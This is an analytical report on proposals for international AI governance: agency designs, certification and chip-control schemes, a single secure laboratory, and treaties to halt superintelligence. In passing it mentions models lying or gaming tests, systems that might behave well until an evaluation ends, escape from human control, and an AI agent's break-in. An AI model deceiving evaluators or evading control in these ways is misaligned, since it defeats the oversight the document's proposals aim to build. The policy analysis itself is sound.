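Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and ask who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology". Their criticism is strongest where a government buys a chatbot for clinics that lack nurses. It is weaker against requests for engineers, regulators and testers, because a country needs those people even to decide which AI systems to reject.

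## Designs for an international AI agency

Researchers were drafting designs for an international AI agency years before the Call for Control asked UN members to explore the idea. The designs differ most in what the agency would do. In some, it would only assess evidence; in others, it would audit governments or inspect data centres; and in one, it would be the only organisation that could legally build the most capable models.

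### Why a permanent body

The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds lapsed when France set a different agenda for the next summit, and no permanent office was responsible for pursuing it. As a modest remedy, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a secretariat that would carry work over from one summit host to the next and check whether companies were keeping their promises.

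A standing agency could also employ a team of specialists for many governments to share, since few can hire enough people to test a frontier model. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, write in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully, and that many will simply import rules and tools designed elsewhere.

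Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, but states could share it with an agency in confidence. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA limited access to this material to a few staff who had signed non-disclosure agreements, and let states brief the director general in private. A summit whose host changes every time would struggle to earn the trust that such sharing requires.

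The last advantage is speed in an emergency. An agency with staff on call and an agreed list of contacts might have warned Australia sooner about the OpenAI agent's break-in, if someone had been required to tell the agency. Governments would have no time to agree on contacts during a serious incident that unfolded over a few hours.

None of this needs inspectors or power over national law, but a permanent staff can't make rivals agree. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, doubts that better summits or clearer principles will solve the problem, because states chasing growth don't want rules that slow them down and rivals don't trust each other's restraint. It thinks rapid progress may become possible only "when the costs of inaction become too great". Chesterman and Hall reply that waiting for a crisis would itself be a failure. Even if Chatham House is right, drafting designs now would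 give governments something to work from after an accident.

### Four jobs for an institution

An international AI agency could be any of several quite different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the functions an international body might perform and groups them into four models. People from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote the paper with academics such as Yoshua Bengio.

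The least demanding design is a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess opportunities and risks as the IPCC does for climate change. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile but worried that there was too little research to assess. The latest IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. They also feared that governments would politicise the findings. This model now largely exists in the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Scientific Panel.

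An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. From least to most intrusive, it could have states report on themselves, audit national regulators or inspect large data centres. Setting international standards is usually slow, so Ho and colleagues suggested that a smaller group of states might have to deal with urgent risks first. However, states left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

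A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that private companies serve badly. One precedent is Gavi, which pools money from governments and other donors to supply vaccines. The Collaborative could also offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. Unlike a vaccine, a general-purpose model can help someone do harm, so the risk of misuse would grow as the Collaborative spread its best systems more widely. Many countries would also need engineers and infrastructure before they could benefit much.

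The fourth model, an AI Safety Project, would bring researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power, much as CERN brings physicists together around shared equipment. The researchers would need access to companies' models, which the companies might refuse for fear that the models would be copied. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the developers who most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as a partial solution.

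These models can be combined, and a government can support one while opposing another. The Trump administration's objection to "centralized control" applies mainly to stronger forms of the second model.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues, including two Microsoft employees, designed a version of the second model in detail. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

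The organisation's members would penalise countries that lacked a certificate by restricting trade with them. They could refuse imports that relied on AI from those countries and stop selling them advanced chips. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, describes the penalty as exclusion from "valuable trade relationships". The organisation itself would have no power to fine anyone.

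Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if their government falls short of ICAO's standards. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that break international rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls.

Any country could seek certification, and a smaller group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies and charities. Its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, while still representing other countries. The founding states would pay to set it up, and national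 regulators would do most of the supervision. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.

The division of labour also protects commercial secrets. If foreign officials examined every leading developer, some might take the developers' methods back to their own countries. Under this scheme, American regulators would examine American companies, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. Secrets could still leak through the standards, since choosing a sensible compute threshold may require knowing how efficient the newest training methods are. A state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but other members would then have to trust the recommendation.

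This design probably best answers Michael Kratsios's argument about sovereignty, because national legislatures would still make the laws. An American critic could fairly object that a legislature under threat of losing its export markets isn't entirely free. The bigger gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude any model a government built for its armed forces or intelligence services, however dangerous.

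### A training run under the certification scheme

Suppose that Brazil has joined the IAIO and that a Brazilian company plans to train a model using 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is a hundred times the 10^24 at which Trager and colleagues suggested, in 2023, that licensing might begin. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Brazil passes a law that requires licences for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The IAIO checks the law and Brazil's ability to enforce it, then issues a certificate.
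2. The company applies to the Brazilian regulator for its own licence. It has to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules on earlier projects.
3. Before training begins, the company describes the planned model, including the data, the training method and the hardware. The company or an outside evaluator assesses what risks the model could pose.
4. The data centre confirms that both the company and the project have licences. It must also account for its chips and report the run.
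5. The regulator checks that the company trained the model on the hardware it had declared. How well anyone can do this is a technical question about verification.
6. When the company releases the model, the regulator sets conditions on access, such as protection against theft and against customers retraining the model for forbidden uses.
7. The IAIO audits Brazil's regulator. It normally has no need to enter the company's offices.

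If Brazil refused the audit, the IAIO couldn't carry it out by force, but it could withdraw the certificate. Other members would then apply their own trade laws. A bank in Germany might have to stop using the Brazilian model, and Brazil could no longer import advanced chips from members.

The training run might still finish, because the data centre would keep the chips it already had. The chip ban would mainly hurt the company's next model. If the run itself were dangerous, losing customers six months later would come too late, so most of the scheme's protection has to come from the checks before training.

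Import bans would also be easier to apply to some products than others. A regulator can tell whether a bank is using a Brazilian chatbot, but not easily whether a Brazilian engineer used the same model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues would still extend the bans to goods with such AI anywhere in their supply chain, though they accept that software is hard to control and that trade rules would have to adapt.

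Members might also be tempted to keep trading with Brazil. In a stronger version of the scheme, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Germany would then have to change its law, and risk its own certificate, to make an exception for Brazil. Punishment becomes the default, whereas under most treaties governments must decide each time whether to punish. But this version depends on a few large markets. If one of them left, others might follow, and the restrictions could collapse.

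### Inspectors and control of chips

Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would examine companies and their data centres directly. Like the IAEA, it would aim both to spread the benefits of a technology and to make sure that people develop it safely. It would set standards, monitor compliance and help members get skills and computing power.

Belfield sets out five phases. Safety institutes would test the new generation of models, then build up their international network. The summits would turn shared methods into safeguards. The agency would later monitor whether companies followed these safeguards, starting with the companies' published documents. Finally, it would try out inspections of data centres.

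Governments have done much of the first two phases; for example, the network of safety institutes completed joint guidance in July 2026. The third phase has gone badly because the Paris and New Delhi summits moved away from safety just when the plan needed them to agree on thresholds. The Call for Control or Britain's G20 presidency might take over that work, but the early phases didn't lead to the later ones as naturally as Belfield hoped.

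Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to make countries comply. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would first set up a registry of who owned each chip. A basic version would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Members would then audit the registry and require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

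The plan takes advantage of the unusually concentrated chip industry, in which a single company controls some steps of production. Developers also have to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier, so a stockpile soon loses its value. If Brazil refused an inspection under this plan, it would lose access to new chips, and no one would have to trace AI through car parts.

China is the plan's main difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of general hostility, China's objections to chip controls and fears of espionage. An agency that excluded the second-largest AI power would leave many leading developers uninspected. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and that the agreement would at least let countries regain access to chips if they accepted checks. That would improve on the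 current restrictions only if China could join, which Belfield considers unlikely.

### A single secure laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. The concern is that if a model can become dangerous during training, testing it afterwards may be too late.

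States would create MAGIC by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions, and any country could join. Members would jointly support the laboratory and share the benefits. The laboratory would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would move slowly to more capable systems if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products for members might be medical discoveries made with narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

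The laboratory would operate under extreme security, keeping its computers off the internet, dividing its scientists into separate groups and vetting them closely. Scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not do similar work elsewhere. Singapore is one suggested location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

Governments would order cloud companies to block large training runs outside the laboratory. Members would also control exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) includes MAGIC in a wider plan with a global cap on compute, so that the laboratory would not have to race against companies. The ban on large training runs raises the same questions as other treaties to prohibit superintelligence.

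Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one laboratory could be slower than many at finding ways to make AI safe, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also acknowledge that opening the project to scientists from every country would make leaks more likely, so they would accept restricting access to the research even if many countries joined the ban. Many members would then have to trust work that they could not see. They don't address whether governments would agree to any of this.

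A monopoly would also concentrate power. If the laboratory built a safe and very capable system, whoever controlled the laboratory's board would have a technology that no rival could match. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", but states would have to agree on voting rules before they knew what the system could do.

The proposals also disagree about whether compute thresholds should fall or rise. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs above 10^24 operations and would lower the threshold over time. Belfield, who cites 10^26, expects such thresholds to rise. These thresholds serve different purposes. A limit meant to prevent developers from reaching a certain ability has to fall as better methods reduce the compute required, while a rule meant to cover only the few largest projects has to rise as those projects grow. An agency that used one threshold for both purposes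 would probably fail at one of them.

Other joint projects would add a new developer without banning existing ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and protect its members' sovereignty. Emmanuel Macron has similarly suggested that independent countries pool their compute. Such a partnership would have to keep up with companies unrestrained by any treaty. Belfield estimated that frontier training runs in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which is a lot even for a group of rich states. MAGIC would have less need to match that sum because it would have no legal competitors.

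### Narrow mandates and broad membership

Several designs limit their scope to win support. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for the EU to launch an organisation concerned only with catastrophic risks. Its charter would exclude privacy and bias because governments disagree too much about them. Switzerland's ICT4Peace Foundation, which proposed trading access for restraint, also keeps the binding core of its design narrow. ICT4Peace (2026) compares this core to the rules that governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, which applied only to banks whose failure could bring down the whole system.

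Bayer's organisation would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation. States could veto its basic standards but not its technical enforcement. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours if an AI system seemed to be escaping control. This is the most developed plan for acting in an emergency, although someone would still have to alert the organisation.

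The organisation would enforce its principles mainly through APIs, the connections through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's servers. It would keep a register of licensed APIs for high-risk models, and could strike off those who broke its principles, revoke their access keys or publish their names. Bayer also proposes an internet domain, ".aiapi", so that customers could recognise a licensed service.

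This would work reasonably well against a customer who misused a hosted model, since the developer could cut that customer off, but less well against the developer, who controls the servers and could keep using the model privately. Bayer acknowledges that closed systems and unregistered APIs could bypass the register. These gaps are serious for an organisation meant to prevent loss of control, which could begin inside a company before it sells anything. The register also would not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

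Mark Robinson, an adviser on science diplomacy at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses more on who takes part. In 2025 he argued for an agency that would give governments, industry and the Global South a stake in shaping the rules. He also wants to act before a crisis, according to RegulatingAI's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025). Having a stake would give each group a reason to join, but someone would still have to settle disputes, such as when a company wants to release a model and a government wants to wait.

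Most of these plans cover funding in less detail than membership. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* suggests that foundations pay for a prototype now, without waiting for governments to finish negotiating. A foundation could hire staff quickly, while governments can be slow to provide money, as the UN's Global Dialogue, which depends on voluntary contributions, shows. But a privately funded body would have no authority to inspect anyone, and states might distrust its donors. It could still do useful work on evidence and testing methods until governments took over.

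### What the companies proposed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policies on high-risk uses. OpenAI's leaders had wanted a stronger body in 2023. Trager and colleagues list an essay from that year by Sam Altman and two co-authors among the proposals for central monitoring and inspection on the IAEA's model. The reported functions of the 2026 body did not include inspection.

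Altman returned to the subject on 2 July in the Financial Times, calling for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. Chesterman and Hall replied four days later that his proposal would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that he had left out the UN. They wanted companies to be heard but not to set the terms.

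Their own agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments regulate and give them a trusted place to share information. It would not license every model. They would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies, because waiting for unanimity would prevent any action. The United States and China would eventually be needed, but the agency could start without either. A coalition without them could agree on a good test but would have no way to make most leading developers take it.

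AI companies have several reasons to want an international body. They would rather pass one set of tests than supply the same evidence to a dozen governments. Common rules would also stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones abroad. And an accident at one company could turn the public against them all, as nuclear accidents turned people against the nuclear industry.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) gives more detail on what the company wants from the US government. OpenAI would accept mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, annual outside audits and duties to report serious incidents. In return, it wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and legal certainty for companies that share safety information with one another. The last request is reasonable, since competitors who cooperate may otherwise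 face antitrust claims.

Two other provisions favour the developer more plainly. The government's evaluators could recommend changes but could not block a release. If they missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. A deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but this one would also reward them for releasing models faster than officials could test them. An international body with the same powers would achieve common tests but could not block a release based on the results.

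OpenAI also asked the US government to strengthen chip export controls only weeks after backing a body that included China. The two positions are compatible, but Beijing would have an obvious reason to doubt an invitation from a country that was tightening those controls at the same time.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the organisation that inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, joined the call in September. In their Time article, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), they cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that people have governed before. The two examples support quite different agencies, because nuclear inspectors visit plants while the World Health Organization relies largely on governments to report outbreaks.

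### The designs compared

The table places each design on the ladder of coordination, which runs from shared science (1) to limits on development (6). The Call for Control is closest to several of the designs because it asks for standards, verification and a way to convene states. But it proposes no penalty for states that stay out, and the certification and chip schemes both depend on such a penalty. The EU AI Act makes market access conditional on following safety rules, but for companies rather than countries.

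| Design | Main functions | Whom it would check | Sanction | Highest step | Nearest government text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Assess evidence | Nobody | None | 1 | UN resolution creating the Scientific Panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor | States, perhaps data centres | Possible loss of trade or access to AI | 4, perhaps 5 | Call for Control |
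| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Build or buy AI and distribute it | Possibly members, as a condition of access | Possible loss of access | Outside the ladder | WAICO's founding agreement |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Joint safety research | Nobody | None | 1 | Mission statement of the safety institutes' network |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Set standards, certify countries | National regulators; companies on request | Trade restrictions | 5 | EU AI Act |
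| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Set standards, inspect, share benefits | Companies and data centres | Loss of advanced chips | 5 | Call for Control; American chip export controls |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Develop advanced AI as a monopoly | Cloud companies and chip buyers, through member states | Ban on large training runs; chip export controls | 6 | None |
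| International AI Governance Organisation (Bayer) | License access to models, respond to emergencies | Developers and users of hosted models | Removal from the register; loss of access keys | 4 | Call for Control |
| International AI agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Gather evidence, support common tests and incident reports | Nobody at first | None | 3 | Call for Control |
| US-led body with China (The Express Tribune) | Develop benchmarks, share information on risks | Nobody, as reported | None reported | 3 | Paris Declaration |

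## Proposals to halt or prohibit superintelligence by treaty

Supporters of a prohibition want states to agree that nobody will build superintelligence, at least until scientists can show that people would stay in control of it. Most designs for an international AI agency assume instead that companies will keep building more capable models and that someone should supervise them. Supporters of a prohibition think supervision would fail for superintelligence because neither the companies nor their supervisors would know how to make it safe.

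### Why supervision might not be enough

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Its argument starts from how developers make models. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers to predict what the model will do in a new situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers try to stop their models from lying and from gaming tests, with only partial success.

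Developers can usually correct a present-day model that misbehaves and try again. They might not get a second attempt with a system that outperformed people at every cognitive task and pursued the wrong goals. Aviation inspectors can ground an unsafe aircraft because engineers know what makes an aircraft safe. Inspectors at a superintelligence project could check its security and paperwork, but they would have no comparable knowledge of what makes such a system safe.

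Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, given that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. Readers who think the chance is far lower have much less reason to accept their plan.

The halt would have to be global because a country gains little by stopping alone. By one estimate, an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years if it were not enforced elsewhere.

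This supports a halt better than a permanent ban, because it doesn't show that people will never learn to control superintelligence. But many developers think they learn to control stronger systems by building slightly weaker ones first, and a halt would end that. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but they consider learning by building too dangerous when nobody can predict which training run will produce a system too capable to control.

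### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, which would give each country a veto, and could add members later. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day. Other states could join the coalition and propose amendments, but the Council could ignore their proposals. China usually complains that a few countries write the rules for everyone, but under this draft it would be one of those countries.

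The technical body would apply different rules according to how much compute a training run used:

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

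The prohibition would start at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties. Some models that anyone can already download exceed that limit, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using those models but couldn't retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and chose low ones because nobody knows where the danger begins.

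In the middle band, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A French university training a medium-sized language model would therefore need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical systems and other uses it considered safe.

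### Chips and research

A limit on training would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, and large data centres could stay where they were.

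The cut-off is 16 chips because a hidden cluster that small would be too slow to be much use to anyone violating the treaty. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

Members would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent even between members, since a country could join, build factories and then leave.

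The most unusual part of the draft is its ban on some research. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

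The agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

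Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It would also be hard to do fairly, because officials would have to classify a new training method before anyone knew what it could do, and the same method might improve medical and general-purpose models equally.

### When a country breaks the agreement

If the United States suspected a secret training run in a member country other than China, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the United States and China both agreed to an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

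If these steps failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The country that acted would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, and the Council would review it afterwards.

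The procedure works much less well against the two leading members, China and the United States, because the Council needs consensus and either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and act on it. Each would comply mainly because it feared what the other might do.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain a possible target if it later worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

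### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and a halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intent. Experts would need to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Once the conditions were met, development would resume in a single, globally monitored project.

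These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. Methods that work on weak systems might not work on strong ones, and the halt would prevent anyone from building strong ones to find out. Either the United States or China could also refuse to lift the restrictions, so whichever country was behind when the halt began might need its rival's permission to catch up.

Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable of solving it might be too dangerous to rely on. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

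Since no government was ready to sign such an agreement in 2025, they also describe how states might work up to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give each other advance notice of large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, though neither government has described it as a step towards a halt.

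### A treaty with a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Strict oversight would begin automatically above a compute threshold, but development would pause only if auditors found unacceptable risks.

The auditors would test the model for dangerous abilities and check whether attackers could steal it. They would also look at how the developer managed risk, much as the IAEA interviews staff at nuclear plants about their attitudes to safety. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. The existing network has no such power, and China is not a member.

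The main advantage of waiting for a trigger is that governments could sign the treaty without first agreeing on how serious the danger is. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign expecting that no pause would ever come, while a worried government could sign because it expected one. If the sceptics were right, the world would lose little beyond the cost of the audits.

But the treaty would depend on a good test, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge is still far off. Small changes in wording can alter a model's results, and no one can list every dangerous ability in advance. They quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a good score on a biology test doesn't prove a model dangerous, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon.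 Righetti suggests a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts do the work.

Such a trial might convince a reluctant minister that a model was too dangerous to release. A convincing trial for loss of control is harder to imagine, because a system capable of escaping might behave well until the test ended.

The danger may also follow soon after the warning. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate it grows more than fivefold in a year, so models could go from well short of a trigger to well past it between two annual reviews.

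Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence. Much stronger models exist now, and an agreement signed today would have to deal with them.

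The effect of a conditional treaty depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who designed their own treaty, want developers to prove that their systems are safe, but accept that developers can't yet fully explain how those systems reach their conclusions. If a conditional treaty required that proof, no developer could provide it, and the treaty would work as a prohibition. If auditors instead had to prove danger, development would continue whenever the evidence was unclear, which may be most of the time.

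### Support in parliaments, but not from governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A year later the idea had reached legislatures in Britain and the United States. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected the bills in both countries with fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

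In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, the campaign group ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

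The group is unusually broad, but it includes only about one in twenty members of the two houses. The government told them that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, has pressed the same case in the Commons. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced a debate for 26 October and reported that he wanted Britain to restrict the development of superintelligence and pursue an international agreement to control it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate for 19 November and described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the October debate may not have gone ahead as planned.

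On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 draft agreement, a permanent ban gives researchers no conditions to work towards. The ban would also bind only the United States, and Scher and colleagues estimate that this might delay superintelligence by about six months unless other countries followed.

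Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* in Time on the same day. Miotti wrote, "Instead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now." Miotti also helped to design MAGIC, the proposed laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI, so this is a long-standing position rather than a reaction to the summer's incidents.

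No government appears to have endorsed a prohibition. British ministers want the country to develop and deploy "the most advanced AI", as Narayan put it the day before Sobel introduced the bill. Zac Goldsmith, a peer who signed the ControlAI letter, asked the Foreign Office what it was discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. The answer, which UK Parliament published on 28 September, described safeguards, shared research and the network of safety institutes, but did not mention a ban. The Trump administration sees no grounds for even a pause, and China has not endorsed any limit on what companies may build.

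### Lost benefits, cheating and war

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, cost industry and financial markets money, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it would give governments tools that an authoritarian leader could abuse.

A halt could mean losing very large benefits if more capable AI would cure diseases or make poor countries richer. Scher and colleagues reply that people would still have existing models and new specialised systems for medicine and science. These would provide many of the benefits, but not those that need a more capable general-purpose model. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would, but under a halt neither could choose how much risk to take.

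Some proponents of a treaty respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that continuing on the current path would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away or impossible, governments would have gained powers to track researchers for very little benefit.

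Cheating is a harder problem because the draft leaves the chips intact. By its figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about three hours, and one a hundred times larger in less than two weeks. If a country expelled the inspectors, the others would have very little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give them years to respond, but it would also end the everyday use of AI that makes the agreement tolerable.

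Scher and colleagues' main reply is that winning a race to build something nobody can control would be no advantage. That should deter a leader who believes it, but one who thinks their own scientists have solved the control problem would still be tempted, and secrecy would make the mistake hard to correct. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

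The threat of force is probably the greatest obstacle. The draft would allow members to attack countries that never signed it, and justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would disagree, because that article applies to armed attacks, and training a model isn't one. Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules would make force rarer and limit its use. They point out that states already carry out such attacks without an AI treaty, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

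Clear rules might well restrain a strong country that was considering an attack on a weak one such as Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. If American missiles hit a data centre in China, the Chinese government might give little weight to a promise not to regard the strike as provocative.

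## Whether the danger is great enough to need an international body

How much coordination a government should accept depends heavily on how much harm it thinks AI could cause. Almost anyone can see the point of a shared form for reporting accidents, but bombing a data centre to stop a training run makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity. Governments disagree about how great the danger is before they reach any question about treaties or inspectors.

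### The argument from existential risk

People who want states to bind one another usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI capabilities are growing quickly.
2. Methods of controlling AI lag behind them.
3. A failure of control could cross borders and be impossible to reverse. At worst it could kill everyone.
4. Competing states take too little care, because each fears falling behind and the rest of the world would share the harm.
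5. So states must bind one another to take more care.

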